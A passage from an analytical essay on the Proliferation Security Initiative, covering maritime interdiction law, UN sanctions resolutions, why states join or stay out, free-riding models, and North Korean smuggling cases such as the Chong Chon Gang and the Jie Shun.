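The Americans could legally have boarded the ship by force but chose not to. They had the flag state's consent, and Article 9 of the agreement allows reasonable force when a crew obstructs the boarding party. Crail, in *U.S. Navy Turns Back North Korean Ship*, notes that officials did not know for certain what was on board, so a forced boarding might have embarrassed them by turning up only chemicals. Graham adds that it could have cost lives and raised tensions with North Korea. He calls the outcome a qualified success but acknowledges that the decision not to board could count as a failing,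 since the United States had negotiated these agreements for exactly this situation.

Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, argued that the captain's refusal and the ship's return showed American concerns were justified. Both are some evidence for those concerns, but a North Korean crew might have refused an American search whatever the ship was carrying. If the missiles were on board, North Korea got them back and could try again by another route.

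Gary Samore, the White House coordinator for arms control, thought Pyongyang might have worried that Singapore or Malaysia would act against the ship in the strait. Because of the right of transit passage, those two governments would have had a much weaker legal case for acting in the strait than in port. The ship may have turned back because of a risk that was more political than legal. If so, Belize's consent probably mattered most because it showed that the United States had a right to be there.

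Boarding agreements don't help when the flag state is itself the smuggler, so North Korea can also avoid them by shipping under its own flag. Crail quotes a UN sanctions panel that found few North Korean cargo ships used foreign flags. The panel inferred that Pyongyang saw its own flag as the "best available protection against boarding on the high seas".

### A treaty for everyone

Each agreement is between the United States and one flag state. A 2005 protocol to the SUA (suppression of unlawful acts) convention, a 1988 treaty on crimes such as hijacking ships, offers much the same arrangement to any state that joins. The protocol requires its parties to criminalize transporting materials for weapons of mass destruction, and it creates a boarding procedure that also depends on the flag state's consent. A party may declare in advance that others can treat four hours without a reply as consent.

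The protocol's criminal provisions may be its more valuable half, because they give a port authority or a flag state an offence to enforce, which boarding agreements do not. But the protocol binds only the states that join it. Graham wrote in 2011 that it had entered into force but that Asia-Pacific countries, including PSI participants, remained reluctant to sign it despite its safeguards for the flag state.

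### What the Security Council adds

Unlike the PSI, the UN Security Council can impose duties on every state. It does so when it "decides" in a resolution that states "shall" do something. If it "calls upon" them to act, it is urging them rather than requiring them to.

Under the first three paragraphs of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), states "shall" refuse support to non-state actors seeking weapons of mass destruction, outlaw such activity, and establish domestic controls to prevent proliferation. These include controls on exports, transit, transshipment and re-export, with penalties for violations. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, observes that only these three paragraphs are legally binding. Paragraph 10, the passage closest to interdiction, only "calls upon" states to cooperate against trafficking. China insisted on removing the word "interdict" from it.

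The resolution requires governments to create the controls that customs officers need in ports, but it gives nobody a new right to board a ship at sea. A state with no law on goods in transit is probably breaching a binding duty, whether or not it has endorsed the PSI.

The resolutions on North Korea are much more specific, and the Council tightened them in steps. Resolution 1718, in 2006, banned trade in weapons-related goods with North Korea and called for cooperative action that could include cargo inspections. Resolution 1874, in 2009, called on states to inspect suspect ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent, and required them to seize any banned goods they found. A state that stopped a ship like the So San today could therefore rely on a rule that was missing in 2002, because North Korean missile exports are now illegal even if the buyer objects to the ban.

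The Council's Resolution 2375 (2017) has the fullest procedure for the high seas. Inspection still needs the flag state's consent, but a flag state that refuses "shall direct the vessel to proceed to an appropriate and convenient port" for a search. If the flag state neither consents nor directs the ship to port, or if the ship disobeys it, the Council's sanctions committee considers putting the ship on its sanctions list. The flag state must then strike a listed ship from its register. This addresses the problem of the MV Light, whose captain defied Belize without any such penalty, but it works slowly because the committee decides by consensus, and the ship can finish its voyage in the meantime. The resolution's procedure also exempts ships with sovereign immunity.

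Resolution 2397 (2017), adopted three months later, applies to the ships themselves. The EU rule that implements it, reproduced by the legal publisher Better Regulation, requires member states to "seize, inspect and impound" a ship in port if they reasonably believe it has been involved in banned activities. In territorial waters they "may" do so. The authorities no longer have to find anything in the hold, because they can seize a ship for what it did on an earlier voyage. Another EU rule in the same collection requires states to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea through their territory, including at airports and in free-trade zones, so they don't need to suspect a particular container.

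For Iran the main text is Resolution 1929, which the Council adopted in June 2010 by 12 votes to 2, with Brazil and Turkey against and Lebanon abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran*, 2010). It calls on states to inspect suspect cargo on their territory and requires them to seize any banned goods they find. It is weaker on the high seas than the North Korean resolutions, because it only notes that states may request an inspection with the flag state's consent and doesn't order a flag state that withholds consent to send the ship to port. The Council later lifted these measures under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Britain, France and Germany then used snapback, the procedure for restoring them, and the G7 (2025) regards 1929 and five other resolutions as back in force since 27 September 2025. China, Russia and Iran deny that the restoration was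 valid.

The Council could go further if its permanent members agreed. In 2016 it authorised inspections on the high seas off Libya to stop illegal arms, and states only had to make "good-faith efforts" to get the flag state's consent first (UN News, *Security Council authorizes high seas inspections off Libya's coast*). It limited that power to one country and 12 months. In Resolution 2375, it specified that the rules on ships applied only to North Korea and did not establish customary international law, so a coalition could not rely on them for a different target or kind of cargo.

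### Blockade is different

In war, most of the rules on consent no longer apply. A blockade closes an enemy's coast to shipping. The navy enforcing it may stop ships of any flag, whatever they are carrying, and capture those that try to get through. The law of naval warfare requires the navy to announce the blockade, keep enough force there to make it effective and treat all countries' ships alike. Meeting these requirements does not make the war itself lawful.

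The American blockade of Iran in 2026 falls under these rules, but the PSI does not. The restored UN sanctions could not have authorised the blockade. Chatham House explains that Article 41 of the UN Charter covers measures that do not involve armed force, such as economic sanctions, while Article 42 covers military action. Resolution 1929 and the 2017 resolutions on North Korea all rest on Article 41. The blockade is therefore poor evidence of what a peacetime coalition could do, since the coalition would need a suspicious cargo and, on the high seas, usually the flag state's cooperation.

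### The legal objections

China's main objection to the PSI is that stopping ships on the high seas would violate freedom of navigation. Indonesia's foreign minister, Hassan Wirajuda, argued in 2006 that the initiative broke the Convention on the Law of the Sea, and complained that a group of states had created it without a multilateral process. India has attended exercises as an observer but has not joined. When the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, India objected that the Council was making laws for every country. Some Indian commentators regard the PSI as a tool of American policy against Iran.

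The PSI's principles include no right to board ships on the high seas without consent, although objectors criticize the initiative as if they did. Douglas Guilfoyle, a scholar of maritime interdiction, likewise treats the flag state's consent as the normal legal basis for a boarding. The ship-boarding agreements support this reading, because the United States would have had little reason to negotiate eleven of them if it could already board ships without consent.

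Still, the objectors had reasons to doubt that Washington would stop there. Bush had promised the "authority to seize" weapons in transit, and Bolton had rejected the idea that only the Security Council could grant authority. Even the Belize agreement provides that it does not limit boardings on other lawful grounds or prejudice either side's position on international law. One such ground might be pre-emptive self-defence, which the international lawyer Michael Byers had warned about. That argument would be very hard to apply to most cargoes. Even lawyers who accept force against an imminent attack would struggle to show that an attack is imminent when the cargo is machine parts that are years away from becoming a weapon.

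The complaint has more substance in the territorial sea. Critics cite Article 23 to show that ships carrying nuclear materials have a right of innocent passage, and the article does suggest that a dangerous cargo alone is not enough to justify stopping a ship. A PSI state that stopped one on that basis, without a UN resolution or some other offence, would have a weak legal case. But the article sets conditions for ships already in innocent passage, and does not make every such voyage innocent.

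Wirajuda's complaint about process is stronger politically than legally, because states don't need a UN vote to coordinate searches in their own ports, where most interdictions happen. Other governments must still trust their reading of the rules, and the United States has made this harder by never joining the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Admiral Patrick Walsh, then the US Navy's second most senior officer, told a Senate committee in 2008 that staying outside the convention inhibited American efforts to expand the PSI.

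## Who takes part, and why a few states do most of the work

The PSI had more than 50 endorsing states by October 2003, a month after the Paris meeting, and 95 by May 2009, according to National Institute Press. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) has 116 names. But a government can endorse the principles and do nothing else, and the list includes Liechtenstein, San Marino and the Holy See, none of which has a seaport. Other ways of counting participants give much smaller numbers.

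| Group | States | What it takes to be in it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing states, November 2024 | 116 | Publicly accepting the Statement of Interdiction Principles |
| At the 20th anniversary meeting, 2023 | 70 | Sending a delegation to South Korea |
| Signers of the statement on Iran, October 2026 | 56 | Publicly naming Iran as a target |
| Signers of an earlier statement on Iran, October 2023 | 47 | Publicly naming Iran as a target |
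| At the Tokyo exercise, December 2025 | 26 | Sending experts for three days |
| Operational Experts Group | About 20 | Helping to plan exercises and meetings |
| Ship-boarding agreements with the United States | 11 | Accepting a binding procedure for boarding requests |
| Hosts of the Asia-Pacific exercises since 2014 | 6 | Organising an exercise |

About 70 governments attended the PSI's 20th anniversary meeting (Davenport 2023, *PSI Celebrates 20 Years*), almost the same number as in Warsaw in 2013 and Washington in 2016. That many seem to care enough to send someone, regardless of how many have endorsed the PSI.

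Signing the Iran statements takes a little more, because the signer has to name a target. On 2 October 2026, a year after snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran, a group of endorsing states promised to help enforce them. The Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026) and Garantzioti (2026), of the Cyprus News Agency, both put the number at 56. A similar group had made a narrower promise about Iranian missiles and drones in October 2023. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on UN Security Council resolution 2231 Transition Day* (2023) lists 47 signers, including the United States, and Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) likewise refers to Latvia and 46 others. *UN Missile Sanctions on Iran Expire* (Davenport, 2023) gives 48 instead, a figure that probably comes from counting the United States separately from the 47 countries that the State Department said had "joined" it, as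 quoted in Persian Heritage's *US Remains Committed to Slowing Iran’s Missile Program*.

The law firm Baker McKenzie puts the number of endorsing states in 2023 at 106, which would mean that 44% of them signed the first statement. If the total was still 116 in October 2026, 48% signed the second.

The absences from the 2023 list suggest that support is softest in some of the places where cargo changes ships. Singapore, Malaysia, Turkey, Oman and the United Arab Emirates are all endorsing states, but none of them signed, even though Khan's network had relabelled its centrifuge parts in Dubai. Every member of the European Union signed except Malta, which has a boarding agreement with the United States. Only five of the eleven countries with such agreements signed: Antigua and Barbuda, Belize, Croatia, Cyprus and Panama. The list is weak evidence of what the missing states would do, because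 a government that won't sign a statement may still be willing to stop a shipment quietly.

The groups in the table are also not simply subsets of one another. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Belcher 2011), a Council on Foreign Relations study of the PSI's lessons for nonbinding agreements, lists the 20 members of the Operational Experts Group at the time. None of the eleven countries with boarding agreements is among them. (Belcher counts only ten agreements, leaving out the one with Antigua and Barbuda.) So the governments that plan interdictions are entirely different from the flag states whose permission they need to board ships.

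### Who does the organising

The Operational Experts Group grew out of an earlier Core Group, which set policy and consisted of the eleven founders, later joined by Canada, Norway, Singapore and Russia. As more countries joined the initiative, having an exclusive group at the centre became awkward, and the members gave it up after March 2004. National Institute Press describes the open policy meetings of the next five years as mostly ceremonial. The regular work, which was more technical, went to the experts group, made up of the same 15 countries plus Argentina, Denmark, Greece, New Zealand and Turkey.

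Exercises depend on a similar set of countries. By the end of 2025, five of the six hosts in the Asia-Pacific rotation had organised two exercises each, and New Zealand had organised one. Australia's Department of Defence also lists exercises in Australia in 2003, 2006 and 2010. Many more countries attend than host, but attendance has grown only a little. Experts from 21 countries went to Cairns in 2017, according to the PSI's joint statement (2017), and 21 countries attended in Honolulu in 2022. There were 29 in Sydney in 2024 and 26 in Tokyo in 2025.

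U.S. spending on the PSI is hard to determine because there is no single budget for it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Proliferation Security Initiative* (GAO 2012) that the PSI is a set of activities across several agencies rather than a programme in one. Congress tried to fix this in 2007. Under the U.S. Code's *50 USC 2911*, the president must describe the PSI funding requested for each agency, and the secretaries of defense and state must send Congress a three-year spending plan. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008) found that the administration had not submitted the required budget report, and the 2012 audit still called for steps to meet the reporting requirement.

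Even a complete report would leave out much of the cost. The destroyer that followed the MV Light for several days would presumably have been on patrol somewhere anyway, and the agencies that watched Khan had other reasons to watch. The United States can contribute ships and intelligence to an interdiction because it already pays for them. The same contribution is far more expensive for a country that would have to buy the ships first.

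### Why governments join

Some of this concentration was deliberate. According to Belcher, American officials first approached Britain and Australia, which had supported the United States in Iraq and could recruit others in their regions. They then invited eight more democracies, leaving out governments that they expected to obstruct the agreement or later shirk their commitments. They wanted to agree on a strong text with a few committed states before seeking more members.

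Many later members joined for different reasons. Thailand announced on 18 November 2012, during a visit by President Obama, that it would become the fifth of the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to join. David Santoro and Shahriman Lockman argued in the Bangkok Post (2013) that the ASEAN governments that had endorsed the PSI did so mainly as a concession to the United States. These governments worried about weapons of mass destruction, but less than Washington did, and they put development first. A presidential visit or an offer of training could persuade them to join. Brunei and the Philippines, for example, saw the PSI partly as a way to improve their maritime security.

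The recent African endorsements also followed an American campaign. At the 2023 anniversary meeting Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, called Africa "underrepresented" and promised more outreach there in 2024. Morocco and the United States then held a meeting in Marrakesh for 25 African delegations. According to TASS's *Five more African countries join Proliferation Security Initiative*, Benin, Equatorial Guinea, Ghana, Togo and Zambia joined, and Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Malawi and Nigeria said they were ready to. All four except Malawi were on the official list by November. The eight new African participants account for most of the growth since 2023.

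A government that joins the PSI to please Washington has largely achieved its aim once it joins, and Santoro and Lockman expected such governments to do little afterwards without constant prodding. They also noticed that a country can help without joining. Malaysia was still outside the PSI when they wrote, but in 2010 it had passed a law that greatly strengthened its export controls and made it harder to send sensitive goods through its ports. That law may well have done more for interdiction in port than endorsing the PSI would have.

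### Why some stay out

In 2009 National Institute Press named eight countries as the most important to recruit: Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. Only Malaysia has joined, in 2014. More than 20 states have endorsed the initiative since 2009, so the difficulty in recruiting is specific to these countries.

RAND's *Enhancement by Enlargement* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, looked at five of the countries that had not joined: China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan. RAND weighed the costs and benefits of joining from each country's point of view, then looked for ways to change the balance. This treats refusal as a reasonable response to the terms offered, which seems right, since the five have little in common. Indonesia lies beside the Strait of Malacca and could expect foreign navies to take an interest in its waters. India and Pakistan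 have nuclear weapons and had good reason to be wary because the PSI's founders would not define its targets in advance.

The founders did not want China to take part at the start. Belcher lists several reasons: Chinese sensitivities in the South China Sea, a failed interdiction in 1993 that had damaged relations, and American sanctions on Chinese firms for trading with North Korea. American officials thought China might join and then cheat. They showed China and Russia the principles only once the text was finished. Both countries feared that the PSI would become a de facto blockade of North Korea, but Russia still joined in May 2004.

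The states that refuse to join usually give legal reasons, and some point out that the United States has never ratified the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Belcher suggests that if the United States ratified the convention and these states still refused, their legal argument would look like a "smokescreen".

*Why is the proliferation security initiative a problematic solution?* (2016) offers a more general explanation of why several countries hesitated to join, despite having strong records on non-proliferation and strong reasons to want smugglers stopped. It draws on alliance theory and treats joining as a trade-off between security, autonomy and influence. Joining may make a country safer by keeping weapons from dangerous neighbours, but it may also reduce its autonomy, because powerful partners will ask for favours that are hard to refuse. It may or may not give the country influence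 over what the group does.

The PSI's informality matters most for how much influence its strongest members have. A formal organisation's votes and procedures restrain its strongest members as well as its weakest, but an informal group restrains the strongest much less. This hardly matters to a government that trusts the United States, but it gives one that doesn't a reason to stay out. The article compares countries with different attitudes to American dominance. It finds that the United States, its supporters and nuclear-capable states favoured the PSI mostly because of their security interests, while the states that rejected it did so largely because they opposed American dominance.

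This explanation fits India and Indonesia quite well. Both, like South Africa, belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that keep their distance from the major power blocs. Santoro and Lockman recall that prominent members of the movement saw the PSI, launched within months of the invasion of Iraq, as more evidence of American disregard for formal arms control. The explanation is less convincing for states with nuclear weapons, since China, India and Pakistan all have them and none has joined. It may also overstate how much refusal is a matter of principle. Pakistan had sent a military plane to collect missiles from North Korea only a year before the PSI began, so it had practical reasons to be wary of an interdiction group.

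Russia is the most important country to have left. It was a member of the experts group but suspended its participation in 2022, according to TASS, and it is not on the 2024 list. Also in 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine and, according to evidence that several Western governments gave the UN, received Iranian drones in breach of UN restrictions. Davenport reports that the two countries also discussed ballistic missiles. Iran was one of the PSI's two original targets, and Russia, as its customer, had little to gain from helping to catch its shipments. No treaty procedure delayed Russia's departure, though one probably would not have kept it cooperating.

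### Why members leave the work to others

Many states that have no objection to the PSI do very little for it. Economists' standard explanation is free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit of a common effort while leaving the work to others. States can free-ride on interdiction because it is a public good. Stopping a weapons shipment protects every country that the weapon might have harmed, including those that did nothing to help. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that large groups will usually provide too little of a public good unless one member gains so much from it that it is willing to provide it alone. The smaller members then tend to free-ride on the largest.

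Suppose a shipment would do 100 units of harm if it arrived, 30 to one leading state and 1 to each of seventy others. Stopping the ship costs 10 units, borne by whichever state does it. The group as a whole would gain 90, but any of the seventy would spend 10 to avoid a loss of 1. Only the leader would act, for a net gain of 20, and the other seventy would avoid 70 units of harm between them without paying anything.

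That is Olson's result, and it isn't too bad, because the ship gets stopped. But if the ship is in a small state's port, the leader has no right to act there, however willing it is. Only the small state can stop the ship, and it would lose 9 by doing so, so the leader has to offer it at least 9. The leader would give up to 30 rather than let the ship go, so any offer between those amounts would benefit both.

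The leader and the small state have much less room to agree if the cargo may be innocent, which is what actually worries customs agencies. Let *p* be the probability that the cargo is what the leader thinks it is. The small state's expected benefit is now only *p*, so it needs a payment of at least 10 − *p*. The leader will pay at most 30*p*. They can agree only if 30*p* is at least 10 − *p*, which means *p* must be at least 10/31, or about 32%. For the whole group, stopping the ship would be worthwhile at any probability above 10%.

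If the small state must also pay compensation of 20 whenever the cargo turns out to be innocent, it needs 30 − 21*p*, and the threshold rises to about 59%. These numbers are invented, but real liability rules do make a port state wait for much stronger evidence than its partners would want.

Retaliation can prevent a deal altogether. In the earlier example of a cargo that is certainly guilty, suppose the small state expects to lose 25 in trade with the buyer's country if it acts. It now needs 34, which is more than the leader will pay. The ship sails, even though stopping it would cost 35 in total and prevent harm of 100. The other sixty-nine states could cover the missing 4 for about 0.06 each, but each would prefer that the others pay.

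Governments seldom pay one another cash for help with a container. More often they offer training, equipment or political favour. In January 2026 the United States and 40 other countries met in Prague to discuss the restored UN sanctions on Iran. Several of them planned to receive American technical assistance, and one purpose of the meeting was to obtain commitments from them, according to Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026). For the PSI, Belcher similarly suggests that the United States donate ships and help countries write their laws. National Institute Press suggests using existing aid programmes to encourage membership, without making aid directly conditional on it.

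Such payments often reward a country for endorsing the PSI rather than for inspecting cargo, because Washington can easily see an endorsement but usually can't see whether customs officers are looking hard at containers. In the example, the leader pays its 9 when the small state signs, perhaps years before the ship arrives. When the ship arrives, the small state still faces a cost of 10 for a benefit of 1. Aid that lowers that cost, such as a scanner, a trained inspector or an insurance scheme for mistaken seizures, should work better because it would still be in place then.

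### The weakest port

In the example, one willing state is enough to stop one ship, but smugglers can choose their route. Jack Hirshleifer, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), showed that some public goods depend on whoever contributes least. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall on their own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

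Ports can work in the same way. Suppose smugglers can use three ports, where officials intercept 60%, 40% and 5% of illicit shipments. Smugglers who know this will use the third port, and 95% of their shipments will get through. If the first port spends heavily to go from 60% to 90%, the overall interception rate stays at 5%, because nobody was smuggling through that port. If the third port improves from 5% to 30%, the overall rate rises to 30%. Once the third port passes 40%, smugglers move to the second, and further improvement at the third doesn't help until the second improves too.

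This picture is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that smugglers know the rates. If they chose ports at random, officials would stop 35% of shipments on average, and improving the first port to 90% would raise that to 45%. Real smugglers are somewhere in between, since they learn from losses but can't be sure which inspectors are paying attention. That is an argument for keeping some interdictions secret, even though secrecy makes it harder to see which members are doing their share.

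The example also assumes that a shipment passes through only one port. If it had to pass through both the second and the third, and each had an independent chance of catching it, officials would stop 43% of shipments. Good inspections at one port can then make up for poor ones at another, provided that smugglers can't avoid the better port. This is why geography matters so much in Belcher's list of gaps. Egypt controls the Suez Canal, and Indonesia and Malaysia lie along the Strait of Malacca. Malaysia's entry in 2014 probably helped more than several endorsements from countries that few cargo ships visit. The law of transit passage limits what Malaysia can do in the strait, but it doesn't apply in Malaysian ports.

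The ports example implies that the most active members would often do more good by paying to improve other countries' ports. They put much of their effort into exercises with one another, and their own ports are probably already among the better ones.

### How well this fits the PSI

Some of the evidence fits the free-riding account closely. Britain considered negotiating its own boarding agreements with the flag-of-convenience states but, Belcher reports, decided the American ones would be enough, since allies could call on them if necessary. That was reasonable, because a second set of treaties would have been partly a waste of effort. But it left the United States to negotiate the agreements and to board ships when needed.

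National Institute Press also found in 2009 that some members of the old Core Group had lost momentum and that some newer participants had never been as active as they should have been. It mentioned tighter budgets as one possible reason exercises had become less frequent, but noted that countries outside the original group were leading more of them.

Other evidence fits Olson's theory less well. New Zealand, Norway and Denmark are small countries that could easily have left everything to the United States, yet all three joined the experts group. They must get something from taking part that they would not get otherwise, which might be influence with Washington, training for their own forces, or a say in how the PSI interprets the law. The 2016 article's trade between security, autonomy and influence explains these countries better than Olson's theory does, at least in its simplest form.

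Other things can also look like free-riding. A country may do nothing because it has no law to act under, or because no suspect cargo has come its way. It may believe the threat is exaggerated, and so not see itself as benefiting from others' efforts. And a country that looks idle may have stopped several shipments without telling anyone. Belcher suggests that participants report their interdictions to one another, with the sensitive details removed, and points out that states already report on how they carry out UN sanctions. Until participants share such reports, nobody outside a few governments can say with much confidence who is free-riding.

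### Should the promises be binding?

Belcher thinks the PSI should stay as it is. A treaty would have been slow and might have been watered down to satisfy everyone. A pledge among a few like-minded governments could be quicker and stronger. The negotiations were still heated. France wanted more references to international law and more time. John Bolton replied that the principles were not binding and could easily be changed later, although he never intended to change them. He also reminded the other officials that their heads of government had already agreed to the idea, and said that anyone who disliked the text could leave, but nobody did.

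The lack of procedure let the founders finish in three months, but it also let one official push the text through, which shows why some governments distrust informality. The text has proved hard to change. Belcher observes that reopening a nonbinding agreement needs nearly as much consent as reopening a treaty, and could destroy a compromise that was hard to reach.

The best evidence for the PSI's informal approach is how few states joined the nearest binding alternative, the 2005 protocol to the SUA convention. By 2011 only 13 states, with about 7% of the world's merchant tonnage between them, had ratified the protocol, while more than 95 had endorsed the PSI. But these numbers overstate the PSI's advantage, because a state that ratifies the protocol has to change its criminal law, while one that endorses the PSI only promises to review its laws. The 13 ratifying states might therefore be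 more useful than several dozen endorsing states that have no offence to prosecute.

Belcher cites anecdotal evidence that at least a few participants would leave the PSI if it became binding. A formal decision-making process might also take longer than a ship's stay in port.

Those who want binding duties can reply that the need for speed in 2003 no longer justifies an informal pledge, since the principles now exist and the question is whether states act on them. Belcher accepts that a pledge encourages free-riding and makes it easier for states to choose when to comply. Under a treaty, states would face greater consequences for refusing, and participation would have more legitimacy, perhaps even in countries that object to a group led by Washington. The 2016 article argues that informal arrangements also increase distrust of American power among the states that stay out, making the arrangements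 less effective in the long run.

A duty to interdict would change the outcome in the port example only if the small state lost at least 9 by breaking the duty and others could tell that it had. Often they couldn't, because the port authority can say that the evidence was too weak or that the ship had already left, and sometimes this will be true. Binding duties are easier to enforce when they concern preparation, because anyone can check whether a country has a law on goods in transit, or whether its customs agency has to pay for honest mistakes. Resolution 1540 already requires such laws, although Belcher finds it hard to imagine the Security Council punishing a state for implementing the resolution badly.

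In practice, the PSI has combined the two approaches. The United States began with a loose pledge among governments it trusted, then negotiated binding boarding agreements with flag states whose cooperation was important but not guaranteed. Belcher calls this a hybrid and thinks the order helped, because the pledge made the later agreements easier to obtain. The hybrid puts binding rules where a refusal would do most damage and leaves the rest flexible. But the binding agreements are all bilateral. Congress included a "multilateral mechanism" for coordination and compliance among the PSI improvements in its 2007 law, and the PSI still has nothing that really fits that description.

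The PSI also has no common fund, which is the obvious remedy in the port example. If every state paid a tenth of what it stood to gain, the leader would contribute 3 and the seventy others 0.1 each. That would cover the cost of 10, and every state would be better off, including the one with the ship in its port. Each of the seventy would still do slightly better by letting the others pay, so the contributions would probably have to be compulsory. Governments that joined because the PSI required so little of them might not agree to that.

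## The record against North Korea

The PSI's founders named North Korea as one of their two target countries in 2003. Much of what outsiders know about North Korea's smuggling comes from the UN Panel of Experts, which the Security Council created in June 2009 under Resolution 1874. For almost 15 years, the panel's members examined cargo, wrote to shipping companies and governments, and published their findings.

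### Two cases from 2009

Days after the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1874, the North Korean freighter Kang Nam 1 left port, apparently for Myanmar. American officials suspected that it was carrying weapons, and the destroyer USS John S. McCain followed it. The resolution allowed an inspection at sea only with the consent of the flag state, in this case North Korea. At the end of June the ship turned around and went home. Nobody has publicly established what was on board.

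It is also unclear why the ship turned back. Myanmar may not have wanted it to arrive with an American warship behind it. Under the resolution, states also had to refuse fuel to suspect North Korean ships, which would have made a long voyage harder. The delivery failed but North Korea kept the cargo, as happened with the MV Light two years later.

On 11 December that year, Thailand seized about 35 tons of weapons from a plane that had landed to refuel on its way from North Korea, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2010). The plane, a large Soviet-designed Il-76 freighter, had stopped in Bangkok. The Thai government told the Security Council's sanctions committee that the cargo included rockets, fuses, rocket launchers and rocket-propelled grenades, and that the plane was bound for Tehran, according to International Business Times' *Seized North Korea arms were bound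 for Iran*. The official flight plan listed Colombo, Sri Lanka, as the destination. IPIS (2010), a Belgian research institute, found inconsistencies in both the cargo papers and the flight plans.

Thailand's legal position was simple because the plane was on its territory and Resolution 1874 required states to seize any banned arms they found. The police arrested the crew of four Kazakhs and a Belarusian. American intelligence had tipped off the Thais, according to a Bangkok Post story cited in The Guilfordian, a student newspaper.

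When it wrote its first report, the UN Panel of Experts (2010) knew of six cases that governments had reported to the committee under Resolution 1874. None involved goods for nuclear weapons or ballistic missiles. The Panel thought either that nobody had stopped such goods or that governments had considered such cases too sensitive to report.

### The Chong Chon Gang

In July 2013 Panamanian authorities stopped a North Korean ship, the Chong Chon Gang, at the Atlantic end of the canal, reportedly because they suspected it of smuggling drugs (Haun 2014, *UN Places Sanctions against North Korean Shippers*). They found 25 shipping containers and six trailers under more than 200,000 bags of sugar. The UN Panel of Experts (2014) lists two disassembled MiG-21 fighters, 15 MiG engines, parts of surface-to-air missile systems and ammunition.

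The ship had collected the weapons at the Cuban port of Mariel on 20 June, then loaded sugar on top of them at another port. The captain had "secret" instructions for hiding the weapons and preparing a false declaration to the canal authorities. Ocean Maritime Management, the company that really ran the ship, repeatedly told Panama that the only cargo was sugar.

Cuba said the weapons were its own and that North Korea was going to repair and return them. It argued that sending them there was not a "supply, sale or transfer" under the sanctions, because Cuba still owned them, and that the ban on "maintenance" did not cover repair. The Panel rejected both arguments. If ownership were decisive, any country could get around the embargo by lending or leasing weapons to North Korea.

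Panama kept the weapons, released most of the crew and offered to release the ship on payment of a fine. The search, which had been for drugs, had larger consequences later. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Ocean Maritime Management in July 2014 and listed its ships in a 2016 resolution. Governments then kept those ships out of foreign ports, according to the UN Panel of Experts (2017). North Korea lost the normal use of the fleet, at least until it found ways to disguise the ships.

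### The Jie Shun

The Jie Shun left North Korea on 23 July 2016 with a North Korean captain and a Cambodian flag. For most of the voyage the crew kept the ship's automatic identification system, which broadcasts its name and position by radio, switched off. They turned it on only in busy sea lanes, where a missing signal might have attracted attention. On 11 August Egypt stopped the ship in its territorial waters south of the Suez Canal. Officials found 79 crates under about 2,300 tonnes of iron ore. The crates held 24,384 disassembled rocket-propelled grenades and materials for another 4,616. The UN Panel of Experts called it the largest seizure of ammunition in the history of the sanctions on North Korea.

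The shipping papers described the crates as pump parts loaded in Nanjing, China. The shipper's listed address was a hotel in Dalian, another Chinese port. One of the men behind the ship used an email address belonging to a company linked to the MV Light.

The Washington Post reported that the United States had warned Egypt that the ship was coming, and that Egypt was the buyer, according to Daily Sabah's *Egypt denies North Korea arms bound for its military* (2017). Egypt's foreign ministry denied this, but a later Panel report found that the grenades carried the name and address of a Cairo arms factory, according to NK News' *Seized N. Korean ammunition was headed to Egyptian ballistic missile producer*.

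If the Panel was right, one part of the Egyptian state seized grenades that another part had ordered. Egypt received a great deal of American military aid, so it had good reason to act once Washington knew about the ship. In 2017 the Trump administration froze or delayed nearly $300 million of that aid, partly over Egypt's deals with North Korea, according to The Times of Israel's *Egypt secretly ordered more than 30,000 grenades from North Korea*. Egyptian soldiers had blown up some of the grenades in November 2016 while the Panel watched. Cambodia also removed the ship from its register.

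### The Wise Honest

The Wise Honest, one of North Korea's largest bulk carriers, carried coal. The Security Council restricted North Korean coal exports in 2016 and banned them on 5 August 2017. The ship last broadcast its position on 4 August 2017, according to the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2019).

A commercial satellite photographed the ship at a North Korean coal dock on 14 March 2018. About two and a half weeks later, Indonesia detained it some 2,800 miles to the south. It was carrying 25,500 tons of coal, according to Courthouse News, and its papers listed Nakhodka, Russia, as the coal's origin. In November, an Indonesian court convicted the captain of offences involving the ship's documents, which is close to the "broken tail-light" approach.

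The United States then used banking law to take the ship itself. Prosecutors traced more than $750,000 in payments for the March voyage through American banks. Clearing those payments was an illegal service to North Korea under American law, so the government could claim the ship as property involved in the crime. A magistrate judge issued a seizure warrant in July 2018, prosecutors filed the complaint in May 2019, and a court awarded the ship to the United States that October. FreightWaves' *US to sell North Korean ship, pay proceeds to torture victims’ families* reports that the judge ordered its sale to benefit the families of Dong Shik Kim and Otto Warmbier, two victims of the North Korean government.

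This method doesn't require the flag state's consent or a treaty on ships, but it does require a payment in dollars and a foreign government willing to hand over the ship.

### What the PSI contributed

| Case | State that acted | Had it endorsed the PSI? | Reported reason for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang Nam 1, 2009 | United States | Yes | American suspicion of weapons |
| Bangkok flight, 2009 | Thailand | Not until 2012 | American tip-off |
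| Chong Chon Gang, 2013 | Panama | Yes | Suspicion of drugs |
| Jie Shun, 2016 | Egypt | No | American warning |
| Wise Honest, 2018 | Indonesia | No | Unclear |

Three of the four governments that seized something had not endorsed the PSI at the time. The fourth, Panama, had endorsed it and had a boarding agreement with the United States, but the agreement was irrelevant to a North Korean ship in Panama's own canal. Cambodia, an endorsing state, struck the Jie Shun off its register, but not until 17 days after Egypt had stopped the ship. There is no public evidence that the PSI was decisive in any of the five cases.

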